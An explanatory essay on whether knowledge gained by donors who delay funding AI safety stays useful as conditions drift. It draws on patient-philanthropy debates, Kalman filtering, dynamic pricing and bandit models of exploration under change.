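# Whether lessons learned while waiting to fund AI safety stay valid as AI changes

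## The case for waiting to learn, and what it assumes

Donors who want to reduce the risks from artificial intelligence can spend their money now or keep it for later. They fund AI safety, which includes technical research on making AI systems behave as their developers intend, and policy work on how companies and governments handle those systems. Money set aside for such a cause but not yet spent is a *reserve*. A common argument for holding a reserve, the *learning case for waiting*, is that the donor expects to know more in five or ten years about what works, so a dollar spent then will do more good than a dollar spent today.

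A donor who waits hopes to learn *lessons*, meaning beliefs about which interventions work, or how well, that could change where the money goes. The donor learns a lesson in one year and uses it in a later one. In between, the methods for building AI systems may change, a different company may take the lead, or a government may pass a law. The strength of the case for waiting to learn therefore depends on the lessons that remain valid after such changes.

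Most of the thinking on the subject comes from effective altruism, a movement that uses evidence and reasoning to find out how to do the most good with a given amount of money or time. Waiting to give is a much older practice. According to Founders Pledge's *Investing to Give* (2020), Benjamin Franklin left £1,000 each to Boston and Philadelphia on condition that the money grow for 200 years. By 1990, Boston had $5 million and Philadelphia had $2.3 million.

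### Learning apart from the other reasons to wait

Holding a reserve can let a donor give more later even if they learn nothing, because invested money grows. In *Phil Trammell on how becoming a ‘patient philanthropist’...* (Wiblin, Lempel and Harris, 2020), the economist Philip Trammell noted that US stocks had returned over 7% a year for a century. At that rate, money roughly doubles every decade and grows about a thousandfold in a hundred years.

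Better opportunities may also turn up. The philosopher William MacAskill gives the example of gene drives, a genetic technology that might one day eradicate malaria cheaply. Only a donor who had saved money, rather than spending it all on bed nets, could fund it. In *When should an effective altruist donate?* (2019), MacAskill calls this strategy "watch then pounce". In his simple model of it, the best option today is worth 1. Each year there is a 10% chance that an option worth 2 appears, and otherwise the best available option loses 20% of its value. Over seven years the chance that the better option appears is 52%, so waiting for it is worth at least 1.04, slightly more than giving at once. The options change over time in this model, but the donor always knows what each one is worth.

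Learning affects how well a donor chooses among giving opportunities, so MacAskill treats it separately from changes in the opportunities themselves. Confusing the two leads to mistakes. For instance, *Two arguments against patient philanthropy* includes the objection that if investments do not outgrow the economy, giving opportunities could become more cost-effective only if the world got worse. This overlooks learning, because a donor who chose better could do more good with the same money even if the opportunities stayed the same or got a little worse.

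Much of the case for waiting rests on learning, according to estimates by Founders Pledge, a charity that advises its members on giving. Its researchers compared giving now with investing for ten years and then giving, for a donor who cares about the long-term future. They multiplied three factors: financial returns, the chance that the money still goes to good causes, and the difference in cost-effectiveness between the best opportunities they could find at each date. They estimated a 70% chance that waiting does more good, mostly because of financial returns. On average, waiting did nine times as much good as giving now, mainly because of the difference in cost-effectiveness. The experts they surveyed thought learning would do the most to raise cost-effectiveness, and many saw a meaningful chance of a more than tenfold improvement. For donors who want to help people alive today, an area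 where researchers have already learned much of what is easy to learn, the average fell to 2.1 times.

Founders Pledge acknowledges that these are expert guesses with a very wide spread (the 90% interval for the main estimate runs from 0.1 to nearly 40). But they do show that the case for waiting is vulnerable if lessons go out of date before the donor can use them, because the estimated gains from learning made waiting look so much better than giving.

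### Who pays for the learning

Hoeijmakers (2020), in *The case for investing to give later*, named two sources of learning. *Exogenous* learning happens whatever the donor does, as scientists publish, other charities try things out, and moral thinking develops. Donors bring about *endogenous* learning themselves, by funding research or trying out a programme. MacAskill had made the same distinction a year earlier without the labels. He observed that most new information comes "almost for free" but that some requires giving now, for instance to a young charity that can then report what it finds.

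If the knowledge will arrive whether or not anyone pays for it, the donor may as well keep the money invested until it does, but if somebody has to pay for it, the donor has a reason to spend part of the reserve early.

Trammell's argument is about exogenous learning. He says that most people, looking back over the past thousand years, would rather philanthropic money had been saved for today's donors than spent by the donors of the time. He infers by induction that today's donors should expect their successors to know better too. He adds that development economics, farm animal welfare and the study of the long-term future are all young fields in which people are still changing their minds. Howie Lempel, one of the interviewers, objected that a thoughtful donor in the 1950s or 1960s might well have worked on preventing nuclear war or eliminating smallpox, which still look like excellent choices.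 Trammell conceded that there were arguments on both sides, but warned that hindsight makes it easy to pick out the people who happened to be right. He also accepted that the argument "can't run forever", because views will settle at some point and the donor should then start giving.

In *Estimating the philanthropic discount rate*, Dickens (2020) very tentatively suggested that in young causes, such as reducing the risk of human extinction, learning might improve the best available use of money by something like 10% a year. On that assumption, a donor should postpone spending until learning slows down. But he noted that opportunities might disappear just as fast, and that in practice there is no clear line between spending money and doing research to learn how to spend it.

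The charity evaluator GiveWell funds research to inform its later grants. Brown, in *How does research affect philanthropy?*, describes a $4 million grant for a trial of New Incentives, a programme in northern Nigeria that offers cash to encourage childhood vaccination. The effect on full vaccination was 1.7 times GiveWell's previous best guess, and more than $100 million in further grants followed. In 2025 GiveWell made 18 grants, worth about $39 million, specifically to get information for future decisions (GiveWell, *Investing in Information for Greater Future Impact*, 2026). Brown, Salisbury and Ball (2025), in *Valuing Information as a Philanthropic Funder*, point out that money spent on research is not available for programmes.

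Whether learning is free also depends on who is waiting. A small donor can wait for trials that others fund, but if every donor to a cause waits, nobody runs the trials. This matters more in AI safety than in global health, where governments and aid agencies pay for most of the work. One commenter on Hoeijmakers's essay noted in 2020 that effective altruists supplied a very large share of the money for AI risk. For such a group, much of the learning that seems exogenous to each member is learning the group has to fund itself.

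### An example with two programmes

Suppose a donor has $1 million and must choose between two programmes. One does 2 units of good per dollar and the other does 1, but current evidence doesn't show which is better. A donor who gives today has an even chance of picking the better one, so the expected return is 1.5 units per dollar, the same as from splitting the money equally. A donor who waits until the better programme is known gets 2 units per dollar. Knowing which is better is therefore worth half a unit per dollar, a gain of one third, or 500,000 units on the full $1 million.

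Now let some time pass between learning the answer and spending the money. Call the chance that the ranking still holds *p*. If it no longer holds, suppose that the donor is back at the start, with an even chance of picking the better programme. Then

expected gain = *p* × 0.5 units per dollar.

If *p* is 0.9, the donor keeps most of the benefit, 0.45 units. If *p* is 0.2, the donor keeps only 0.1 units, a gain of less than 7% over guessing on day one.

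This failure is fairly mild, because the old lesson merely stops helping. If the ranking instead reverses when it fails, and the donor does not notice, the donor gets 2 units with probability *p* and 1 unit otherwise. The average is 1 + *p*, which is *p* − 0.5 more than guessing would give. The lesson therefore adds nothing when *p* is 0.5, and below that the donor would do better by guessing.

### The hidden assumption

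The simple learning case sets *p* equal to 1, assuming that what the donor learned will still be true when the money goes out. MacAskill wrote that a donor's state of information is unlikely to get worse over time. Dickens argued that learning must eventually slow to nothing because "There must be some best action to take" and donors will gradually get closer to it. Both remarks make sense if the relevant facts don't change.

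A situation is *stationary* if its underlying facts stay the same while people learn about them, and *non-stationary* if those facts change. Medicine has good examples of stationary facts. Wiblin and his colleagues mention that a donor two hundred years ago could not have known to hand out bed nets against malaria, since nobody yet knew about germs. But germs were already causing disease, and what doctors eventually learned about them stayed true. (Bed nets also did not exist yet, so their arrival was a new opportunity as well as a lesson.) A belief such as "this company's leaders take advice from outside safety researchers" is much less secure, because it can be correct in March and wrong by December.

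So MacAskill's remark holds for a donor's files, which only grow, but the lessons in them can come to fit the world less well. This can happen through *drift*, a gradual change in the facts that a lesson describes. If a company slowly falls behind its rivals, for example, advice about how to influence it matters a little less each year. It can also happen through a *break*, a sudden change that can make a lesson worthless at once, such as the company shutting down.

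Drift can be described by a *depreciation rate*, the share of a stock of knowledge, research or influence that stops being useful each year. If the rate is constant at *δ* and the loss is continuous, the share still useful after *t* years is *e*^(−*δt*). The *half-life*, the time it takes to lose half the value, is ln 2 divided by *δ*. A rate of 10% a year gives a half-life of about seven years, and a rate of 35% gives about two. In the example of the two programmes, if *p* falls with a half-life of five years, the one-third gain shrinks to a sixth when the lesson is five years old and to a twelfth when it is ten. A constant yearly chance of a break produces the same curve on average, but each lesson then keeps its full value until a break removes all of it.

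The age in this calculation is the lesson's age when the donor uses it, which may be much less than the time the donor has been waiting. After waiting ten years, for example, a donor might act on evidence from last month or on a study commissioned in the first year.

GiveWell's *How Do You Value Information?* uses coffee shops to illustrate why it matters how long a lesson stays useful. Someone who plans to buy coffee near the office every day for a year might sensibly start by trying all five shops, but this wouldn't be worthwhile for someone in town for a weekend conference. In that example the lesson stops being useful because the customer leaves, but the same would happen if the customer stayed and the shops kept changing hands.

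How long a result stays useful can also decide whether real research is worth funding. Brown gives a sample calculation for a $2 million trial. The trial has a 30% chance of leading GiveWell to move $10 million a year from programmes that do 10 times as much good per dollar as handing out cash to one that does 11 times as much. Brown assumes that GiveWell would keep funding the better programme for ten years. On those figures, each dollar spent on the trial does about 12 times as much good as cash, slightly more than the 10 times it would do in existing programmes. If the result stayed useful for only five years, the trial would be worth roughly 7 times cash, and GiveWell should not fund it. The break-even point is about eight years. A result about a vaccination programme may well stay useful for that long, but a result about AI is less likely to, because AI changes quickly.

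Some work on AI safety does account for research going out of date. *The optimal timing of spending on AGI safety work* (Cook and Corlouer, 2022) models how fast funders should spend to prepare for artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that can do most of what human minds can do. In the model, spending builds up stocks of research and influence, and both can lose value. Research becomes less relevant as the main methods of building AI change, and influence fades if the developers who listen to safety funders become less likely than their rivals to build AGI.

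### Three ways a lesson can fail

Lessons can fail even if the world doesn't change. The people who understood a lesson may leave, so that an organisation forgets something that is still true. Or the lesson may never have been true, as with GiveWell's early estimates of the cost of saving a life, which were too low. In 2009 GiveWell estimated that the charity VillageReach spent under $1,000 per infant death averted. Dickens notes that GiveWell's estimates rose for some years afterwards as staff corrected what GiveWell itself described as excessive optimism.

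Waiting makes sense when early lessons were never true, since more time and more studies will expose them. But if a lesson was true and conditions have since changed, further study of the old conditions will not make it valid again, which is a reason not to rely on what one learned early. The question of whether lessons about AI safety stay valid is mainly about lessons that become outdated in this way.

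It can be hard to tell which kind of failure has occurred. GiveWell put $250,000 towards a new trial of No Lean Season, a programme that encouraged seasonal migration for work. Earlier trials had found that it raised migration by 22 to 40 percentage points. According to Brown, the new trial found no effect in 2017 and an increase of 12 points in 2018, which roughly halved the programme's estimated cost-effectiveness and took it below GiveWell's bar for funding. The early trials may have overstated the effect, or something about the programme or the places where it ran may have changed. GiveWell could redirect the $5 million a year it would probably have spent on the programme without knowing which explanation was right, but a donor deciding how far to trust the next early result would need to know.

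## Why learning reaches a ceiling when conditions drift

When a donor keeps studying a situation, each new piece of evidence improves their estimate, but the estimate also gets a little worse each year as the situation slowly changes. Eventually the two effects balance, and waiting longer makes the donor no more certain.

The simplest model of a drifting quantity, the *local level model*, shows where that balance lies. It has two equations, which Koopman (2016), in *Local Level Model*, applies to the yearly flow of the Nile:

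observation = true value + noise

next period's true value = this period's true value + random step

For a donor, the true value could be the good an intervention does per dollar, and an observation could be a trial or an evaluation. The noise has variance *r* and the random step has variance *q*. Variance is the average squared error, so its square root is the typical size of an error. A period can be any length, but Sabatini (2026) explains in *Is the sample mean a Kalman filter in disguise?* that *q* grows in proportion to that length, so the *q* for two years is twice the *q* for one. The examples below set *r* to 1, so a single observation typically misses the true value by about one unit.

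### When the true value stays put

If *q* is zero, the donor can average all the observations. The variance of the average after *n* observations is *r*/*n*, which is 0.1 after ten observations and 0.01 after a hundred. It keeps falling towards zero as the donor makes more observations.

The donor's initial beliefs soon stop mattering. *ECE531 Homework Assignment Number 10 Solution* (2011), from an engineering course at Worcester Polytechnic Institute, covers the case of someone whose initial guess has variance *A* and whose observations each have noise variance *r*. After *n* observations, the variance of the estimate is *Ar*/(*nA* + *r*). If *A* and *r* are both 1, this is 1/(*n* + 1), so the initial guess counts as much as one extra observation.

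Even here, learning slows down. After the first ten observations, the donor needs ten more to halve the variance, then twenty more to halve it again. But a donor who waits long enough can make the variance as small as they like.

### When the true value drifts

When conditions drift, the donor needs a method that gives recent observations more weight. The Kalman filter does this, and it is the best possible method if the model's assumptions hold. Rudolf Kálmán introduced it in the early 1960s, when engineers needed to process noisy signals from aircraft and spacecraft as they arrived. The filter repeats two steps.

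First, a period passes and the true value changes by a random amount. The donor's estimate doesn't change, but its variance rises by *q* to *P*, the variance just before the next observation.

Then the donor makes an observation and moves the estimate part of the way towards it. The fraction of the way is

*K* = *P*/(*P* + *r*),

which is close to 1 if the old estimate was poor and close to 0 if the new observation is very noisy. The variance after this step is *rK*.

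Early on, an observation removes far more variance than drift adds. As the estimate improves, each observation removes less, until it removes exactly *q* and the variance returns to the same level every period. At that point

*P* = *rP*/(*P* + *r*) + *q*.

Multiplying out gives *P*² − *qP* − *qr* = 0, and the positive solution is

*P* = (*q* + √(*q*² + 4*qr*))/2.

The variance always converges to a constant in models of this type whose rules stay the same over time, a general result that *Filtering and Smoothing* cites from a textbook by Durbin and Koopman.

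If *q* is 0.01, the true value typically moves by 0.1 in a period, a tenth of the error in one observation. Even with this little drift, *P* settles at about 0.105, and the variance just after each observation settles at about 0.095. Without drift, a hundred observations would have brought the variance down to 0.01. If *q* is 1, the variance after each observation never gets below about 0.62. This table gives the variance just after the latest observation for a donor who starts out knowing nothing.

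| Observations so far | No drift | *q* = 0.01 | *q* = 0.1 | *q* = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| 2 | 0.500 | 0.502 | 0.524 | 0.667 |
| 5 | 0.200 | 0.212 | 0.299 | 0.618 |
| 10 | 0.100 | 0.126 | 0.271 | 0.618 |
| 20 | 0.050 | 0.099 | 0.270 | 0.618 |
| 100 | 0.010 | 0.095 | 0.270 | 0.618 |
| Long-run limit | 0 | 0.095 | 0.270 | 0.618 |

These limits are the ceiling on learning. For slow drift, the limit is roughly √(*qr*). If more research funding quadruples the number of observations per period, the effect is the same as cutting *r* to a quarter. Without drift, that would cut the variance to a quarter, but with slow drift it only halves it.

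Noisy evidence lowers the ceiling too. QuantEcon's *Reverse Engineering a la Muth*, an economics lecture, uses a drift variance of *q* = 1 and a noise variance of *r* = 25. It gets a variance before each observation of *P* = 5.52 and a gain of *K* = 0.181. The variance after each observation is about 4.5, compared with 0.62 when *r* is 1. Evidence about AI safety is probably noisy, because nobody can count the catastrophes a grant prevented the way researchers can count vaccinated children in a trial.

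### How long an observation keeps its weight

The Kalman filter's estimate is a weighted average of everything the donor has observed. Once the variance has settled, the latest observation has weight *K*, the one before it *K*(1 − *K*), the one before that *K*(1 − *K*)², and so on. An observation's weight therefore halves every ln 2/(−ln(1 − *K*)) periods. That is about 6.9 periods if *q* is 0.01, 2.2 if *q* is 0.1, and 0.7 if *q* is 1.

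With the slowest of these drifts, the latest ten observations carry 63% of the weight, however long the record is. With the fastest, the latest observation alone carries 62%, so someone with forty years of evidence is in practically the same position as someone with four.

Economists used weights like these before they could justify them. In 1956 Milton Friedman suggested that consumers forecast their income by averaging past income, giving older income steadily less weight, because this seemed plausible. According to QuantEcon, John Muth found in 1960 that Friedman's rule is the best one when income is a drifting value plus noise. Trusting recent evidence more is therefore correct for facts that drift, but it wastes older evidence when the facts are stable.

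The half-life of an observation's weight depends on the noise as well as the drift, so it differs from the half-life of a lesson. In QuantEcon's example, *q* is 1, but the weight takes about 3.5 periods to halve rather than 0.7, because new observations are so noisy that old ones remain worth keeping. A donor may still rely on a five-year-old study because little has changed, or because nobody has produced anything better.

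### What happens when the donor stops looking

If there is no new observation, only the first of the filter's two steps takes place. The estimate stays where it was and its variance grows by *q* each period. Lecture slides from the American Economic Association give a general formula for forecasting *h* periods ahead, and for the local level model it reduces to

variance after *h* periods = current variance + *hq*.

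Thilker (2026), in *State space models, 2nd part*, uses the same technique for missing observations as for forecasts several steps ahead. The two problems are identical, so a donor who stopped gathering information in 2020 and spends in 2030 is acting on a ten-year forecast.

At *q* = 0.01, ten unattended periods raise the variance from 0.095 to 0.195. Much of the learning is lost, since a donor starting from nothing reaches about 0.2 after only five or six observations. At *q* = 1, the same ten periods raise the variance from 0.62 to 10.6, so the old estimate is far less accurate than a single fresh observation.

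Suppose the drifting quantity is the gap in cost-effectiveness between two programmes, and the donor's latest estimate puts the first one ahead by 0.5. If *q* is 0.01, the probability that the first programme is better is 95% just after the donor's latest observation and 87% after ten periods without another. If *q* is 1, the probability over the same ten periods falls from 74% to 56%, little better than guessing.

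### What this means for a donor who waits

A donor learns most from the early observations. At *q* = 0.01, the first ten observations bring the variance down to 0.126. The next ten lower it by only another 0.028, and all later observations combined, however many there are, lower it by less than 0.004. At *q* = 1, the donor has learned nearly everything they can after three observations. A donor who expects to know much more in twenty years than in ten is implicitly assuming very slow drift.

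Dickens expected learning to slow down because donors would gradually close in on the best action. In this model, the gains from waiting run out much sooner and the donor never gets close to certainty, because new observations eventually only replace knowledge that has gone out of date. At that point, research is still needed to keep the donor's knowledge current, but a donor who counts it as progress towards a better decision later will wait too long.

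Drift gives a donor who keeps observing no reason to hurry. At the ceiling, they are as well informed in year 30 as in year 20, so they can keep waiting for investment returns or better opportunities without losing knowledge, provided they keep paying for the observations. A donor who learns early and then only holds the money becomes less well informed as conditions drift.

The timing of research therefore matters as well as the amount. Suppose a donor can afford ten yearly observations and will spend the money in year 20, with *q* at 0.01. The variance when they spend is 0.226 if they observe in years 1 to 10, 0.126 if they observe in years 11 to 20, and 0.150 if they observe every second year. Without drift, all three schedules would give 0.1. At *q* = 1, the early schedule gives 10.6 and the late one 0.62.

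The last observation before spending carries more weight than any other, but how much it reduces uncertainty depends on the speed of the drift. After the ten unattended periods at *q* = 1, a single new observation cuts the variance from 10.6 to 0.91, most of the way back to the ceiling. At *q* = 0.01, it only cuts the variance from 0.195 to 0.163. So a donor can neglect a fast-changing field for years and recover with one good study just before spending, while a donor in a slow-changing field needs a series of recent observations.

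The variance doesn't depend on what the observations turn out to be, so, according to lecture notes from Stanford, its whole path can be computed before the first observation arrives. A donor could therefore work out today how much more they would know after five or ten years, if they knew *q* and *r*.

### What it costs to ignore drift

A donor who doesn't realise that conditions are drifting will average all the evidence equally. If the true value does drift, the actual variance of that average, as an estimate of the current value, is

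*r*/*n* + *q*(*n* − 1)(2*n* − 1)/(6*n*).

The first term shrinks as observations accumulate, while the second grows because more of the evidence describes conditions that have since changed. At *q* = 0.01, the average is most accurate after about 17 observations, when its variance is 0.11. After 100 observations, its variance has risen to 0.34, the same as it was after three, but the donor believes it is 0.01. The remedy is to give old evidence less weight or discard it, and the rules for doing so depend on how conditions change.

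Sabatini shows the same problem in a simulation. A filter with the right value of *q* follows the drifting quantity throughout, while a "sleepy" filter with *q* set to zero responds less and less to new data, so its estimate falls behind the quantity. Sabatini concludes that mildly overestimating *q* is often less dangerous than underestimating it.

Even a donor who allows for some drift can misjudge its size, which makes their estimate less accurate and also misleads them about how accurate it is. Suppose *q* is really 0.01. Donors who think it is 0.1 or 0.001 both end up with an actual variance of about 0.17, but the first believes the variance is 0.27 and is too cautious, while the second believes it is 0.03 and is badly overconfident. Overconfidence is probably the worse mistake for someone deciding whether they have learned enough to commit a large reserve.

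### Where the model breaks down

Princeton's *One Dimensional Kalman Filter* (2025) first assumes that all the constants are known ("No learning!"). A donor has to estimate *q* and *r* from the same observations they use to estimate the true value, and can easily mistake drift for noise. In *Dynamic model*, Lopes (2026) simulates a hundred observations with a true *r* of 1 and a true *q* of 0.5, and reports estimates of 0.87 and 0.63. These errors hardly affect the ceiling, which comes out at 0.49 instead of 0.50. They matter more once observation stops, because the error in *q* then adds up each period. After ten periods without observations, the estimated variance is 6.8 and the true variance is 5.5. A donor who gets one evaluation a year and doesn't know which model is right will know much less about *q* than Lopes, who had a hundred observations and the right model.

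The noise may not stay constant either. In one part of the WPI exercise, the noise variance grows by 10% each period. The weight on new observations falls towards zero and the variance of the estimate keeps rising, so there is no stable ceiling. Something similar could happen to a donor if AI companies published less about their systems each year. In another part, the observations become increasingly precise. The donor's knowledge of the present becomes almost perfect, but the forecast for the next period doesn't, because the next random step hasn't happened yet.

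A random walk can also drift without limit, which real quantities often can't do. If something pulls the true value back towards a long-run average, the variance eventually stops growing, even without new observations. WPI gives an example in which the value keeps 90% of its distance from the average each period, with *q* and *r* both equal to 1. The variance after each observation settles at 0.597, so the ceiling is nearly the same as for the pure random walk, where it settles at 0.618. But once observation stops, the variance levels off at about 5.3, whereas for the random walk it keeps rising. For quantities like this, very old lessons are no worse than knowing the long-run average.

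Sudden breaks are a more serious problem, particularly in a field that changes as fast as AI. *State Space Models*, a set of lecture slides, illustrates this with flow records from the Nile. When the records for 1891 to 1920 and 1941 to 1950 are removed, the filter's estimate stays flat across each gap while its margin of error widens. But the construction of a dam in 1898 falls in the first gap, and according to the slides, a break like this can make the error quite large. The margin widens to allow for many small changes, so a single large change can easily exceed it.

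A donor who is still observing when the break comes will do better, but perhaps not by much. At *q* = 0.01, if an intervention's value suddenly drops by one unit, the estimate covers only about half of the drop after seven more observations. The calculated variance stays at 0.095 throughout. It can be computed in advance because it doesn't depend on the observations, but this also means that even very surprising observations can't raise it.

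The model covers a single quantity, while a donor chooses among many programmes. If the programmes' values drift independently, they tend to spread apart, and a donor who keeps watching can switch to whichever has risen most. New programmes may also appear that nobody could have studied earlier. Both are reasons to keep waiting after learning reaches its ceiling, but they are closer to MacAskill's "watch then pounce" than to the argument for waiting in order to learn.

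## How much learning is worth buying when conditions keep changing

The donor in the previous section received one free observation per period. Usually, somebody has to fund a trial or back a programme that may turn out badly to learn anything. Economists and computer scientists use the word *exploration* for trying an option partly to learn about it, accepting somewhat worse immediate results, and *exploitation* for using whichever option currently looks best.

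Change affects the value of exploration in two opposite ways. Old findings go out of date, so the explorer needs new ones. But the new findings will go out of date too, so each is worth less. Researchers have worked out which effect is larger in several settings, mostly involving firms, and their answers differ.

### A seller whose customers keep changing

Keskin and Zeevi, in *Chasing Demand*, study a seller who sets a price in each of *T* periods and then sees how much customers buy. They have in mind businesses such as banks, which can offer each loan applicant a different interest rate. In their model,

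demand = *α* + *β* × price + noise,

where *β* is negative because higher prices put customers off. The best price is −*α*/(2*β*), but the seller knows neither number, and both can change over time. Sales at a single price can't show how customers would respond to a different one, so the seller has to charge test prices now and then and usually gives up some revenue each time.

Keskin and Zeevi measure the cost of not knowing demand by *regret*, which is the share of the best possible revenue that the seller missed in each period, added up over all periods. A regret of 50 means the seller lost the equivalent of 50 periods' best possible revenue, compared with someone who always knew the current demand.

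Regret depends on how much demand changes. Keskin and Zeevi limit that change with a *variation budget*, *B*. They compare demand at a series of dates, square each change and add up the squares. The total can't exceed *B*. They pick the dates that make the total largest, so a long slide in one direction counts as one large change rather than many tiny ones.

They prove that no pricing rule can keep worst-case regret below a constant times *B*^(1/3) × *T*^(2/3). According to *Dynamic Pricing with an Unknown Demand Model* (Keskin and Zeevi, 2014), the smallest achievable loss grows only with the square root of *T* if demand never changes. If we ignore the constants and set *B* to 1, the seller would lose 10,000 periods' revenue over a million periods with changing demand, and 1,000 with stable demand. The average loss per period shrinks towards zero in both cases, but more slowly when demand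 changes.

### Gathering more evidence and keeping less of it

Two pricing rules achieve the *T*^(2/3) rate. In both, the seller tests prices at regular intervals. A *moving window* uses only the tests from a recent period, while *decaying weights* give each test less weight as it ages.

A rough calculation, again without constants, shows how to choose the amount of testing and the length of the window. Let tests take up a share *f* of all periods, and let the window cover the last *w* periods. Testing then costs *fT*. The window contains *fw* tests, so errors due to noise cost about 1/(*fw*) per period, or *T*/(*fw*) in total. Out-of-date tests cost about *Bw*, because each change distorts the estimate until the window has moved past it. The total is

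*fT* + *T*/(*fw*) + *Bw*.

This is smallest when the three costs are equal, which happens when *f* = (*B*/*T*)^(1/3) and *w* = (*T*/*B*)^(2/3). Each cost is then *B*^(1/3) × *T*^(2/3), in line with the theoretical limit. For a million periods, the calculation gives these figures:

| | No change | *B* = 1 | *B* = 8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tests in total | 1,000 | 10,000 | 20,000 |
| Length of window, in periods | 1,000,000 | 10,000 | 2,500 |
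| Tests still in use at the end | 1,000 | 100 | 50 |

Keskin and Zeevi distinguish all the information a seller has gathered from the *relevant information*, the part that still applies to current conditions. A seller facing change should gather more information than one in a stable market, but will end up with less relevant information. With *B* at 1, the seller runs ten times as many tests as a seller in a stable market but can rely on only a tenth as many as that seller can. A donor in a fast-changing field could therefore be right to spend more on research than a donor in a stable field and still know less about current conditions.

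Keskin and Zeevi measure how quickly the seller should discard old evidence by dividing the length of the best window by the whole horizon. The ratio is 1 in a stable market, where all evidence stays useful. With gradual change over *T* periods, it is of order *T*^(−1/3), which is about 1% for a million periods.

The seller can do this without knowing *B*, but may do worse as a result. The guaranteed limit on regret grows in proportion to *B* for a rule that doesn't use *B*, and in proportion to the cube root of *B* for a rule that does. If demand changes eight times as much, the first limit rises eightfold and the second doubles.

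A seller can estimate how fast conditions are changing by holding the price steady and measuring how much sales vary beyond ordinary noise. From 390 simulated observations, Keskin and Zeevi estimated their measure of volatility at 0.505; the true value was 0.5. As with the drift variance in the previous section, a donor with a few evaluations a year would get a much less accurate estimate.

They also let the budget grow with the horizon, as *BT*^*ν*, where *ν* lies between 0 and 1. The seller then has to test more often and forget sooner, and regret grows as *T*^((2+*ν*)/3). If *ν* is 1, demand can change substantially in every period and regret grows in proportion to *T*, so the seller keeps losing the same share of revenue however long the testing goes on.

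How the seller forgets old data also affects regret. In a simulation with gradual change, regret grew roughly as *T*^0.68 with the moving window and *T*^0.69 with decaying weights. A method from other researchers, which discards everything on a fixed timetable and starts again, did clearly worse, with regret growing as *T*^0.73. The seller using it kept having to relearn things that were still true. A foundation that rebuilds its strategy from nothing every few years could have the same problem.

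### Why gradual change can cost more than sudden breaks

A sudden break looks more dangerous than slow drift, but Keskin and Zeevi found that a few large breaks actually cost less.

If every change in demand is at least *δ* in size, the variation budget allows at most about *B*/*δ*² changes. The seller can divide time into blocks of about √*T* periods and run about log *T* tests at the start of each block. If average sales differ enough from those in earlier blocks, the seller discards all the old evidence and starts again. Otherwise the seller keeps it all. Regret under this rule is at most of order √*T* × log *T*, and even in a market that never changes, regret can't grow more slowly than √*T*.

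The Kalman filter in the previous section coped badly with breaks because it had no step like this.

Gradual change is harder because the seller may never notice it. Keskin and Zeevi's proof of the lower bound relies on pairs of demand curves that are difficult to tell apart. For instance, demand might start as 2 minus the price and become 2.1 minus 1.1 times the price. The best price under the first curve is 1, and customers buy one unit at that price under either curve, so a seller charging 1 gets no sign that demand has changed.

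The best price is now about 0.95. By staying at 1, the seller loses 0.23% of revenue per period, or 23 periods' revenue over 10,000 periods. If the noise has a standard deviation of 1, testing enough to be about 76% sure which curve applies would cost roughly 200 periods' revenue, so the seller does better not to test.

Each undetected change costs the seller little, but many can occur over a long horizon. The proof uses about *T*^(1/3) possible changes, chosen so that each costs the seller about *T*^(1/3), either in lost revenue or in testing. These costs add up to the *T*^(2/3) in the lower bound.

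How easily donors can see a change may matter as much as its size. A donor will hear if an AI company closes or a government passes a law. It is much harder to notice that a company's managers listen slightly less to outside researchers each year, especially for a donor who keeps funding the same advisory project and has nothing to compare it with.

However, this result assumes that the number of breaks stays fixed as the horizon grows, so it doesn't cover a field with a new upheaval every year. The limit on regret also grows in proportion to 1/*δ*² as the smallest possible break shrinks. These growth rates describe very long horizons. Ignoring constants, √*T* × log *T* is larger than *T*^(2/3) until *T* reaches about 24 million. A bank might make that many loans, but a donor may make only twenty yearly decisions. The idea that undetected change causes large losses probably applies to donors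 better than the formulas do.

### When learning stops being worth the cost

The seller in Keskin and Zeevi's model values revenue in the last period as much as in the first, so tests have plenty of time to increase revenue. People who value the future less, or whose findings go out of date quickly, may do better to stop learning.

Keller and Rady (1999), in *Optimal Experimentation in a Changing Environment*, study a monopolist who discounts future profits and faces a demand curve that switches at random between two states. They find that the best policy is either to experiment heavily, which tracks demand well, or to experiment moderately, which tracks it poorly. Which is best depends on the discount rate and how often demand switches, and the best policy jumps from one to the other as these change.

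A much simpler example shows how a jump can arise. Say that it costs *c* to find out the current state of demand, and that knowing it earns an extra *g* a year until demand next changes. There is a constant yearly rate of change, *λ*, and the seller notices each change and can pay *c* again to learn the new state. With a discount rate of *r*, learning is worth the cost if

*g* > *c*(*r* + *λ*).

If *g* is $1 million a year, *c* is $4 million and *r* is 5%, learning pays as long as *λ* is below 20% a year. After the first payment, the seller spends an average of *cλ* a year on relearning. This spending rises with *λ* to nearly $800,000 a year just below the cut-off, then drops to zero above it. At a discount rate of 10%, the cut-off falls to 15%. The discount rate and the rate of change have the same effect on whether learning pays, because both reduce what the seller gains from a finding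 after the first few months.

So two donors who disagree slightly about how fast a field is changing could reasonably have very different research budgets. On these numbers, a donor who believes *λ* is 18% should spend $720,000 a year on relearning, while one who believes it is 22% should spend nothing.

Keller and Rady's monopolist has a harder problem, because it can't see when demand switches and some prices are more informative than others. In the regime where it experiments only moderately, the monopolist eventually becomes "trapped" into using only some of the possible prices. A donor in a similar position risks never trying the options that would show that conditions have changed.

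Keller and Rady (1998), in *Market Experimentation in a Dynamic Differentiated-Goods Duopoly*, found a related pattern when two firms compete. The firms experimented temporarily, and were most likely to do so when their environment changed fairly often, but not too often. When information had little value, both firms charged the price that a firm with no interest in learning would charge.

### Choosing among ten changing options

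Donors choose among separate programmes, and success in one may reveal little about the others. Researchers model such choices as a *multi-armed bandit* problem, named after a slot machine with several levers that pay out at different, unknown rates. The player learns about a lever's rate only by pulling it.

In *Chasing a Moving Target*, Posen and Levinthal (2012) used a bandit model to question the common advice that organisations should explore more when their environment changes. In the simulations, an organisation picks one of ten options in each of 500 periods. A success earns 1 and a failure loses 1. The options' chances of success vary around an average of 50%, and the organisation judges each one by the average of all its past results. A setting called *search intensity* controls how willing the organisation is to pick options that look worse.

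Posen and Levinthal added random shocks to make the world turbulent. The probability of a shock ranged from 0 to 32% per period, and each shock gave every option a 50% chance of getting a new, randomly chosen success rate.

With no shocks, the organisation did best with a moderate search intensity, and 78% of its choices succeeded. The best search intensity rose as shocks became more likely, up to a probability of around 1% per period, and fell beyond that.

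Posen and Levinthal explain this by comparing what organisations knew in period 400 with what they knew in period 500, with and without further learning. As shocks went from rare to more common, old knowledge lost value quickly, while new learning replaced a growing part of it. Once shocks were frequent, organisations had little knowledge left to lose, and new findings didn't last long enough to add much.

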